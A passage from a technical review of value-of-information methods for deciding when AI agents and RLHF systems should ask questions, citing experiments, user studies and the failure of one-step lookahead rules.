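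The argument for information gain is most convincing for reward models, because nobody can list in advance the decisions they will affect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The argument is weaker for an agent that asks a user to clarify a single request, where researchers can test both criteria directly.

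Even a trivial preference can matter if it affects enough decisions. Suppose the user in the email example will later have 100 meetings, and the assistant loses 0.1 for each one it schedules at the wrong time of day and never finds out if it guesses wrong. There is a 50% chance that it will lose 10 in total, so asking about meeting times is now worth 5.0, as much as asking about confidentiality.

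### What EVSI would need for a reward model

One way to calculate EVSI for a reward model is to assign probabilities to the decisions it may later affect, then average the value of the question over them. Another is to treat the finished policy as the decision. Let $\pi_D$ be the policy that training produces from the current labels $D$, and let $J_r(\pi)$ be the long-term reward from policy $\pi$ if the true reward function is $r$. The value of asking $q$ is then

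$$\mathbb{E}_{r,y}\left[J_r(\pi_{D+(q,y)}) - J_r(\pi_D)\right]$$

where $r$ comes from the system's current beliefs and $y$ from the answer model. Unlike EVSI, this value can be negative, because training doesn't always make the best use of a new label.

Calculating the value of information exactly would mean training a new policy for every possible answer to every candidate question. Expected error reduction, an older rule from active learning, takes a similar approach by picking the label expected to prevent the most mistakes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists it as a standard method, along with uncertainty sampling. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the main difficulty as finding the large uncertainties "most relevant to policy improvement".

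In simulated worlds, researchers can measure the value of labels directly. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) gave an agent records of past behaviour without rewards, and revealed the rewards for only some states. The agent filled in the missing rewards with zero or the lowest possible reward and learned a policy from the result. The researchers then measured how well that policy performed.

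No simple rule for choosing the states was best everywhere. These are the average returns in two of the worlds when the agent knew the rewards in 30% of the states:

| How the labelled states are chosen | Two rooms | Cliff walk |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 0.5 | -1,275 |
| In proportion to visits in the records | 0.1 | -463 |
| In proportion to visits by the current policy | 0.1 | -93 |

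A few rarely visited states connect the two rooms. Random choice was more likely to include them, while rules that followed the most common paths tended to miss them. On the cliff walk, random choice did worst, and the most useful labels were in places where the agent actually went.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tested a greedy method that repeatedly adds whichever state most improves the trained policy. It did nearly as well as the best possible set of labels. Choosing 25 of 50 states to label this way takes 950 policy evaluations, compared with about 126 trillion to check every possible set. However, each evaluation measures how well a policy performs under the true rewards, and that feedback would be hard to get outside a simulation.

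The best sets of labels included states along the best route and, where movement was unpredictable, nearby states from which the agent could get back to it. They also included traps and other penalties, even when few labels were available. As with the question about the confidential document, a label that prevents a large loss can be worth more than one that resolves a larger uncertainty.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

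*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest savings in labels. The system it describes, developed at Google DeepMind, trains a 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma. Gemma generates 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict which answer in each pair people would prefer. The system then requests feedback on the pair for which these predictions vary most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

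This system matched standard RLHF with 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that with a million comparisons it would match standard RLHF with a billion.

The choice of comparisons accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The standard method collected all its comparisons before training the language model, while the new system updated the model after every 64 comparisons. A version that updated as often but picked pairs at random also did much better than the standard method. The comparisons came from a larger AI model that simulated human choices, and the same simulator judged the finished models. The experiment therefore shows that the system learned the simulator's preferences efficiently, but real people may be less predictable.

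*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its selection rule first chose the prompts on which the model's answers had the highest entropy, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in quality. For models with up to 7 billion parameters, training on these pairs was no better than training on randomly selected ones at producing answers that AI judges preferred, and each round took about 20 times as long.

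The rule did help when training was unstable. When Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to avoid harmful answers, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by about 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge, while active selection left the score almost unchanged. The averages for random selection varied widely because the model collapsed in some runs.

Part of the disagreement between these two studies may come from what they measured. The entropy of a model's answers is a poor guide to uncertainty about people's preferences. Answers to a request for a poem have high entropy because many poems are possible, even if the system knows which ones people would like. Asghari and colleagues measured disagreement about the preferences themselves. The studies also used different models, training methods and numbers of comparisons, so it is hard to say how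 much the difference in measurement explains.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules more directly. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 language models, and each rule picked two of the answers. An AI judge usually decided which was better. They used the comparisons to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement in each trained model's benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

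| How the pair is chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse language model than choosing at random. For the reward model, the two methods did not differ significantly. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, the rules that favored pairs with large gaps in quality produced better language models than random or uncertainty-based selection did with 60,000. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

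The rule in the last row of the table produced the best language model, which is hard to explain with any measure of information. It assumed that the larger model's answer was always better, so it gained no information about preferences from a judge. But in DPO, a comparison also gives the model an example of a good answer beside a bad one, which can be useful even if the label was predictable. A formula that counts only what the label reveals omits this benefit, while the expected performance of the trained policy would include it.

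These results depend on the training method. With two alternatives to DPO, the rule that always paired the same two models did much worse, while random selection did surprisingly well given enough comparisons. The rules that selected for large gaps remained among the best.

A method can also save labels simply by asking less often. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube and had it ask for help only when its progress stalled. By the end of training it always succeeded, and it had used 13.2% of its question budget, compared with 26.6% for a robot that asked whenever it could. A robot that asked at random also always succeeded, and it used 12.6%. The task was simple enough that the timing of the questions hardly mattered.

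### Information per second

The number of questions doesn't fully measure human effort, because some take much longer to answer than others. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore divide a question's expected information gain by the expected time to answer it. They tested this on a system that learns whether people consider words positive or negative. In the table, the total time is the number of questions multiplied by the time per answer.

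| Task for the person | Most information possible | Time per answer | Questions needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 3 bits | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 6.9 bits | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

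Ranking four words needs 85% fewer questions than labelling one at a time, but saves only 42% of the time. Picking one word from four needs more than twice as many questions as ranking them, yet is slightly faster overall. Of the options Martín-Urcelay and colleagues considered, ranking ten words gave the most information per second, and choosing questions by information per second cut the total time by more than 57% compared with single labels.

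The response times came from 83 people picking words and 63 ranking them, but the learning experiments used answers simulated from published ratings. Ranking ten words takes about 44 seconds, and the model assumes that people answer as well after hundreds of these tasks as at the start.

A system can rank questions by information gained per second, but the ranking doesn't show when to stop asking. Bits and seconds have no common unit, so the system can't use the ranking to determine whether another 0.1 bits is worth another ten seconds of someone's time. That depends on what the information will be used for.

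## Do language-model agents that calculate it ask better questions?

In simulated tests, language-model agents that calculate the value of a question usually match or beat agents that don't, often with fewer questions. But the gains are uneven and depend on how well the model can predict the probabilities it would assign after each answer. Studies with real people suggest that the simulated users in these tests are more helpful than real ones.

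Earlier systems needed data on similar users, or a designer's formula, to get their probabilities. A language model can estimate them from an ordinary conversation. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites an early use of the idea from 2018, when Rao and Daumé ranked clarification questions by their expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Two systems from 2026 also decide whether to ask.

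### Estimating the value with prompts

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication*, start with a list of things the user might want and a list of possible actions. At each turn, their system takes these steps:

1. It prompts the language model for the probability of each possibility on the list.
2. It finds the action with the highest expected utility.
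3. It gets a few candidate questions, all yes-or-no or multiple-choice.
4. For each question, the model predicts how the user would answer under each possibility. The system combines these predictions into a probability for each answer.
5. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation, prompts the model for new probabilities, and finds the best action again.
6. It averages the values of those actions over the possible answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.

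If the best question has a positive result, the system asks it, hears the real answer and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

Step 5 replaces Bayes' rule with the model's judgement, so the new probabilities may not average out to the old ones. This can make a useless question look valuable. In the folder example, suppose the model becomes more confident whenever the conversation gets longer, and moves from 0.85 to 0.95 after either answer. Deleting the folder then seems worth 7.5 instead of 2.5, so the system values the question at 5.0, even though it would delete the folder whatever the user said. Cohn and colleagues' definition of gain, which compares the new plan with the old one under the same new probabilities, would value the question at zero.

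Dong and colleagues tested the system on four tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- Guess which of 100 animals the user has in mind. A correct guess is worth 1.
- Diagnose which of 15 diseases a patient has, starting from a real conversation with a doctor. A correct diagnosis is worth 10.
- Predict which of three flights a user will prefer, after seeing five of the user's earlier choices.
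- Buy a product online for a user whose request leaves out details such as size or colour.

They compared it with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, followed a prompt to ask when unsure, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The system matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, though "matched" seems to include some small losses. For example, in the shopping task with a penalty of 0.05 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 with the calculation and 0.54 when it never asked.

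In one diagnosis, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, so an agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped there and been wrong. The system instead estimated the value of another question at 0.70, far above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, so it continued until the thirteenth question and correctly diagnosed constipation.

### When asking costs more

Dong and colleagues combined the animal and diagnosis tasks into a game called mixed 20 Questions. The score adds up ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before subtracting the cost of the questions. These are the results for Gemini:

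| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Calculated value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | -0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never asking) | -0.96 | -0.96 |

Dong and colleagues picked the best alternative after seeing the results, which gives it an unfair advantage. The size of the system's lead is also uncertain. In a more detailed set of results in the same paper, the system leads by only 0.26 (4.05 against 3.79) when the cost is 0.05.

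The loss at 0.10 could have several causes, including that the system looks only one question ahead. That limit can't explain why it did worse than never asking at 0.20. The system asks only when it estimates that the answer will improve its next decision by more than the penalty for asking, and it can stop after any answer. If its estimates were right, each question would raise its expected score. Unless it was unlucky, it must have overestimated what its questions were worth.

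The animal games show how large this error can be. If all 100 animals are equally likely, the system has a 1% chance of guessing correctly without asking. A question with three possible answers (yes, no and maybe) can raise that chance to at most 3%, because the system can make a different guess after each answer. The first question is therefore worth at most 0.02 if the system must guess right after it. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, a system that correctly calculated the value of asking one step ahead would never ask anything.

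Both models asked several questions per game at that cost, so both must have overestimated the value of asking. In one game, the model gave its best guess a 5% chance after the first answer. The next question could have added at most 0.10, but the system estimated its value at 0.26.

This error helped GPT-4.1, because a series of questions is worth much more than the first one alone. GPT-4.1 asked about 11 questions per game, found the animal 74% of the time and scored 0.17 after costs. Gemini asked about four, found the animal only 15% of the time and scored -0.06, which is worse than guessing immediately. Gemini's lead in the mixed game came entirely from the diagnoses. At a cost of 0.20, an agent that asked Gemini's usual seven questions about the patient and none about the animals would have scored about 3.7.

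Dong and colleagues also checked the models' calibration, meaning whether guesses made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Calibration was reasonable for animals and worse for diagnoses. A well-calibrated model can still misjudge a question's value, because calibration covers only its confidence in its current best guess. The question's value depends on how that confidence will change after each answer, and the system overestimated the change even for animals.

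Dong and colleagues emphasise that their system has no threshold to tune, but it needs a utility for every action and a penalty for every question. In these tests, it received the same figures used to score it. A designer would have to estimate both for real users. The tests also used simulated users, prepared lists of actions and closed questions, so they don't show whether the system could generate the right question in an open conversation.

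### Acting first and being corrected later

REVOIR, the system that Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues describe in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, works without a prepared list of what the user might want. When it answers ambiguous questions, its language model writes five interpretations of the request and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR turns these ratings into weights that add up to 1. It then generates five candidate clarifying questions, simulates an answer to each one under each interpretation, and has the model score how well the next reply would satisfy the user.

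REVOIR estimates the value of a later correction with a simple formula. If $G$ is the expected score of replying now, $G'$ is the expected score of replying again after a correction, and $c$ is what the correction costs the user, then acting now is worth about

$$G + (1 - w_{\max})(G' - c)$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the weight of the most likely interpretation. The formula uses $1 - w_{\max}$ as a rough probability that the user will need to correct the reply.

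Suppose the most likely interpretation has a weight of 0.6. An immediate reply has an expected score of 0.5, and a second reply after a correction would score 0.7. A clarifying question would raise the weight to 0.9 and the score of the first reply to 0.7. For simplicity, the example applies no penalty for questions or corrections.

If the first reply is final, asking is worth 0.7 and replying now is worth 0.5, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct it, replying now is worth 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78. Asking first is worth 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, because the user can still correct the reply that follows. REVOIR therefore replies immediately.

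### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on questions with several reasonable interpretations, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed more than once. A language model simulated the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. They also built an otherwise identical version of REVOIR that chose what to ask by expected information gain. The table gives each method's best score with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the average number of times the user had to answer a question or make a correction. ReAct is a standard prompting method in which the model reasons in words before each action.

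| Method | Score, first reply final | Questions | Score, corrections allowed | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| ReAct | 0.541 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| Information gain | 0.540 | 5.3 | 0.577 | 6.9 |
| REVOIR | 0.553 | 5.6 | 0.569 | 3.6 |

REVOIR's main advantage was that it interrupted users less when they could correct it. With the settings that gave its best score in that case, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, compared with 5.2 questions when its first reply was final. The information-gain version scored slightly higher when corrections were possible, but it needed almost twice as many user responses. A larger budget didn't help, and at around ten responses its score was lower.

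The scores were close. Even a model that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619, so there was little room for any method to score well above the others. With the larger GPT-5.4 mini, the information-gain version again came close to REVOIR's score but asked more questions.

Giving a model more time to reason did not make it better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4 mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and the agent asked very few questions at any level above "low". They found similar trends in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to check whether they had understood the request.

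For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering immediately with more than minimal reasoning scored higher than every method that asked questions. Its long answers covered several interpretations. For the question about Santa, it listed actors from four versions of the film. This can be a sensible alternative to asking when the possible answers are short, but the scoring didn't penalise the extra text the user would have to read.

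Models that don't explicitly calculate the value of information also have trouble telling which missing facts matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. In each task, a simulated operator knew facts that were missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others only sounded important. In one task, the best plan changed if vehicle 1 had to return by 10:00 but not if vehicle 2 had to return by 10:40.

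One of the four models asked almost no questions. Before submitting a plan, the other three learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't matter. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions each time but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. A value-of-information calculation could in principle identify which facts matter, but only if the agent first thinks of the relevant possibilities, such as vehicle 1 having to be back early.

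### Results on household tasks

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR in a text simulation of a kitchen, where an agent makes breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The table shows the percentage of preferences each agent satisfied for simulated users whose profiles it had not seen. All the agents used Llama 3.1 70B.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
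|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows every preference | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR reached 58.8% when the examples in its prompt included the tested users' profiles, compared with 44.1% for an agent fine-tuned on those users. The 56.0% result is a better guide to how REVOIR would do with a new user.

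It is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from choosing better questions. REVOIR satisfied more preferences after two questions than the agent that always asked did after 22, which suggests that it also made better use of the answers. How it stored its beliefs also mattered a great deal. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Without example profiles, a version that compared complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct, despite using the same rule for deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't run the information-gain version on this task.

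REVOIR may also have stopped asking too soon. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so a question was worth asking if it would raise the expected share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points. Yet REVOIR stopped after about two questions and finished more than 9 points below the agent that knew every preference. One possible reason is that REVOIR, like Dong and colleagues' system, calculates each question's value as if the system will act straight after the answer.

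### How real people respond

Neither system's authors tested it with live users, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read recorded conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. They disagreed most about answers the simulated user rejected, and would have accepted 10 of those 18. Six of those 10 conflicted with what the user had meant, yet the readers accepted them, so a real user might well have done the same.

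People's corrections can also be less informative than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 planning sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the information the agent needed to fix it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user.

REVOIR simulates a user whose corrections always point towards the intended meaning. Suppose 43% of corrections in the example above were no help. The value of replying now would fall from 0.78 to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.57 × 0.7 = 0.66, while the value of asking first would fall only from 0.77 to 0.74. REVOIR should then ask, but it would still reply immediately if it treated every correction as useful.

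Asking people questions can also make them check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chat assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions spent less time reading each recommendation (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%).

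Some of this difference may have a harmless cause. The assistant followed the preferences people had given in their answers but had to guess everyone else's, so the people it had questioned had fewer reasons to ask for changes. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations. But a better match to their preferences doesn't easily explain why they were less likely to point out a fault in a part of the recommendation that a question had covered (23%) than in a part that no question had covered (37%).

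Both systems leave this effect out and treat a question as changing only what the agent knows, which is one of the conditions for the theorem that free information can't hurt on average. Suppose 10% of an assistant's recommendations contain a fault that causes a loss of 40 if the user accepts it. If asking a question makes users 13 percentage points more likely to accept a fault, it adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.13 × 40 = 0.52, which the system should subtract from the question's expected benefit.

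### What a question costs the user

Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, and REVOIR's penalty for ambiguous questions depends on the number of words. Neither measures how hard a question is to answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) applies a larger penalty to questions that are hard to read or that the agent could have avoided. When people compared two conversations with the same number of questions and judged that one took more effort, their judgment matched this measure 75% of the time.

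Zhang and colleagues also adapted Dong and colleagues' method for customer-service tasks with simulated users. Agents using the adapted method had an attention cost of 30.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, slightly more than the 29.5 for agents that could ask freely, and did slightly worse on the tasks. Limiting agents to between one and three questions lowered attention cost to 13.7, but also lowered their task score from 49.4 to 44.7. This is weak evidence against the original method, because the adapted version scored questions by information gain.

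The cost of a question also depends on what else the person has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other needs to know whether customers can combine two discounts. Whichever question the person answers first, the other agent has to wait. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each agent's question separately always gives the best order. In their simulations, a method that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other had total costs 18% to 31% lower on average than three common rules for deciding when to ask.

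## When does looking only one question ahead go wrong?

Under a one-step rule, a system asks a question only if the answer would, on its own, improve the next decision by more than the question costs. This fails when one answer is too weak to change the decision but two or three together could. The first question then has no value under the rule, so the system never asks it or goes on to the second.

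In the folder example, deleting is worth +10 if the user wants it and -40 if not. If the prior is raised to 0.98, an assistant that asks no one deletes the folder, with an expected value of 9.0. It can also consult independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time. One "no" lowers the probability that the user wants the deletion to 0.845. This is still above the break-even point of 0.8, so the assistant deletes the folder anyway, and a single answer is worth nothing. Two "no" answers lower the probability to 0.377, and the assistant leaves the folder alone.

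Two reviewers both say "no" in 81% of the cases where the user wants to keep the folder and in 1% of the other cases. Two answers are therefore worth 0.02 × 0.81 × 40 - 0.98 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.550. The table shows the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for different numbers of reviewers when the assistant consults all of them before deciding.

| Reviewers | EVSI | Added by the last reviewer | EVSI minus cost, at 0.1 per question |
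|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | -0.100 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.573 | 0.023 | 0.273 |
| 4 | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.322 |

The third reviewer adds little because one "yes" cancels one "no". If two of the three say "no", the assistant is back at 0.845 and deletes the folder.

If each question subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, a one-step rule never asks, because the first answer is useful only for showing when a second is worth getting. A better plan is to ask one reviewer, and ask a second only if the first says "no". Before subtracting anything for the questions, this gains the same 0.550 as always asking two reviewers, because the assistant deletes the folder after a first "yes" whatever the second reviewer says. The first reviewer says "no" in only 11.6% of cases, so the average deduction is 0.112 and the net gain is about 0.44. After a first "no", a second answer is worth 4.74, nearly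 50 times the deduction for asking.

With enough reviewers, the best plan is to keep asking until "yes" leads by one or "no" leads by four. This nets about 0.58 and takes 1.3 questions per folder on average. It stops 89% of unwanted deletions, compared with 81% for the two-reviewer plan and none for the one-step rule.

With these payoffs and prices, an assistant following the one-step rule doesn't ask when its prior is between about 0.970 and 0.993, even though the two-reviewer plan would be worthwhile. An assistant that usually does what its user wants may be in this narrow range much of the time. The plan also requires the reviewers' mistakes to be independent. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's answer half of the time, two answers are worth only 0.145.

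### Increasing returns

Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the value of information for a decision is not submodular, meaning that an extra observation can help more when the decision-maker already has others. In their example, a system can label an item as one of two equally likely types or leave it unlabelled. A correct label scores 1, a wrong label scores −3, and no label scores 0. Each observation points to the right type 75% of the time.

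After one observation, labelling the item is worth 0.75 × 1 - 0.25 × 3 = 0, so the observation has no value. Two observations agree in 10 cases out of 16. When they do, the label is right 90% of the time and labelling is worth 0.6, so the pair is worth 10/16 × 0.6 = 0.375. Krause and Guestrin explain that a decision-maker may need several observations to convince it to change its action.

The guarantee that greedy selection achieves at least about 63% of the best possible value depends on submodularity. In the folder example, the one-step rule gets none of the 0.58 available. Viappiani and Boutilier's version of the guarantee doesn't apply here because it concerns the options within one question, not a series of questions.

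Answers can also be worthless alone because they describe different parts of the same problem. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, 2012) warns that a product recommender can miss a pair of questions that together would greatly change its predictions, because neither question has any effect alone. Suppose an assistant has to book either a meeting room or a video call for two colleagues, who are each equally likely to be in London or Paris. The right booking is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Learning where one colleague is leaves the assistant with a 50% chance of being right, so that answer is worth nothing. Learning where both are makes the assistant certain of the right booking, so the two answers together are worth 0.5.

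The effect is even clearer in the animal-guessing game described earlier. If every answer is correct, seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify any of the 100 animals. At 0.05 per question, all seven cost 0.35 and are worth 0.99 together, but the first is worth only 0.01 by itself.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed more generally that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates this result and examines its assumptions.

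With no information, the decision-maker takes the same decision $a_0$ whatever the answer. With a tiny amount, the best decision after each answer stays close to $a_0$, and a small move away from the best decision has almost no effect on its value. The only other change is in the probabilities of the answers, so the marginal value is

$$V'(0) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,U(a_0,\theta)\sum_y \frac{\partial q(y\mid\theta,t)}{\partial t}\bigg|_{t=0} = 0$$

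The inner sum is zero because the probabilities of all the answers must add up to 1. If information is worth something eventually but nothing at first, its value must rise at an increasing rate somewhere in between. According to Chade and Schlee, this means that nobody in a market for information buys small amounts, and a slight fall in price can move a buyer from buying none to buying a large amount.

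The result depends on two main conditions, and the folder example shows what happens when either fails.

The first condition is that a small change in beliefs must not abruptly change the best decision. At a prior of 0.8, deleting the folder and leaving it alone are equally good, so any evidence can tip the choice. A reviewer's answer is then worth 0.16 for each percentage point of accuracy above 50%. At a prior of 0.98, a single answer is worth nothing unless the reviewer is right more than about 92.5% of the time.

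The second condition is that a little information must not include rare but conclusive answers. Suppose a reviewer recognises only half of the folders that the user wants to keep, but never objects to a wanted deletion. At a prior of 0.98, one answer from this reviewer is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 40 = 0.4. The reviewer who is right 90% of the time recognises many more of those folders, but one answer from them is worth nothing because most of their objections are false alarms. For actions that are nearly always acceptable, a reviewer who rarely raises false alarms can therefore be more useful than one who catches more problems.

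Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, study how to choose the best of several alternatives by measuring them. When measurements are noisy, the value of measuring one alternative repeatedly can follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The medical trial with 10,000 future patients is an example. Its first pair of patients costs £2,000 and produces information worth about £8 in total. A designer who valued one pair at a time would never start the trial, although the best sample size has an expected net benefit of £1.13 million.

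Frazier and Powell point out a paradox that follows from this curve. When there are many identical alternatives, ignoring some of them is often better than measuring them all equally. Suppose an assistant has 100 drafts whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and it can buy 100 ratings, each with an error whose standard deviation is 10. If it gets one rating for each draft and picks the best, the chosen draft is better than average by about 0.25. If it gets 25 ratings for each of four drafts and ignores the other 96, the gain is about 0.46.

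Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that these results depend on how one measures the quantity of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far the posterior is expected to move from the prior, for example by expected information gain in bits, and assumes that for each quantity the decision-maker gets the information most useful for the decision. Marginal returns then never increase, and even the first small amount of information has positive value.

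In the proof, someone allowed half as many bits tosses a coin and gets the full amount of information on heads and none on tails. This gives half the value on average, so half the information can always be worth at least half as much. If an adversary instead picks the least useful information for each number of bits, small amounts are worthless at almost every prior.

The coin toss also works for an assistant that pays by the question. Suppose it has many folders like the one in the example and can afford an average of one question per folder. Asking one reviewer about every folder gains nothing, while asking two reviewers about a random half of the folders gains 0.275 per folder. The assistant would do better still by asking a second reviewer only when the first says "no", which would let it cover about 90% of the folders and gain 0.49 per folder.

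Whitmeyer's result does not justify the one-step rule for human feedback, because people charge for their time rather than for each bit of information. An assistant also can't get a tiny amount of the most useful kind of information if its only reviewers are right 90% of the time.

### Valuing several answers at once

A simple remedy is to calculate the value of a whole batch of answers before deciding whether to ask the first question. Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, developed methods of this kind for choosing the best of several items using noisy measurements. Their semi-myopic plans repeat three steps:

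1. List the batches of measurements that satisfy some restriction.
2. For each batch, calculate the value of making all its measurements and then choosing an item, minus the cost.
3. If the best batch has a positive result, make one measurement from it and start again. Otherwise, stop and choose an item.

The restriction on batches determines how far the method looks ahead. If every batch contains only one measurement, the method is the ordinary one-step rule. Tolpin and Shimony's main proposal, the "blinkered" method, allows any number of measurements of a single item. Their omni-myopic method allows at most one measurement of each item, and an exhaustive method allows every possible batch.

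In the folder example, the blinkered method values a batch of two answers at 0.350 after costs, so it queries the first reviewer, then recalculates after each answer. After one "yes", even perfect information would be worth only 0.09, so it stops. After three "no" answers in a row, one more answer could not change the decision, but three more could. Those three would be worth 0.12 after costs, so it continues. It stops when "no" leads by four. It makes the same choices as the best possible plan, so it also nets 0.58.

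It would not help with the two colleagues, because asking repeatedly about one colleague's location never reveals the other's. The omni-myopic method would find the value of asking about both colleagues, but not the value of asking two reviewers about one folder.

Tolpin and Shimony compared the methods in simulations with independent items. With two items, one of known value, and up to five measurements, the blinkered method improved the result by 0.15 on average over the one-step rule, where the largest possible improvement was 0.5. With four items and up to ten measurements, the improvement was 0.27. They also tested all four methods on five items with up to ten measurements. This table averages the differences over 16 combinations of settings:

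| Comparison | Average improvement in utility |
|---|---|
| Blinkered over one-step | 0.20 |
| Omni-myopic over one-step | 0.02 |
| Exhaustive over blinkered | 0.03 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from considering repeated measurements of the same item. But the blinkered method did worse than the one-step rule by 0.15 in the setting with the most accurate and cheapest measurements. The omni-myopic method also did better than the blinkered method when the items' values were strongly related, so that measuring one item gave information about its neighbours.

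Tolpin and Shimony also describe a real case, in which a system had to choose the focal length for an imaging machine. With the one-step rule, the system measured only settings about which a lot was already known, and it picked an inferior one. With the blinkered method, it measured less certain settings and found the best one. This was a single data set that they considered typical, so the simulations are stronger evidence.

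The blinkered method has a proven limit on how much it can miss when there are two items and one has a known value. When it stops, the best possible plan could gain at most the total cost of the remaining measurements. An assistant that stops with three questions left, at a cost of 0.1 each, has therefore missed at most 0.3. This guarantee is useful when few questions remain and each has a low cost, but it is weak when the budget is large.

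### A shortcut for large batches

Calculating the value of a batch can take a lot of computation, because $m$ yes-or-no answers have $2^m$ possible patterns. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) uses a property of large samples to avoid listing them. The method, first presented in 1991, was designed for medical expert systems that choose diagnostic tests.

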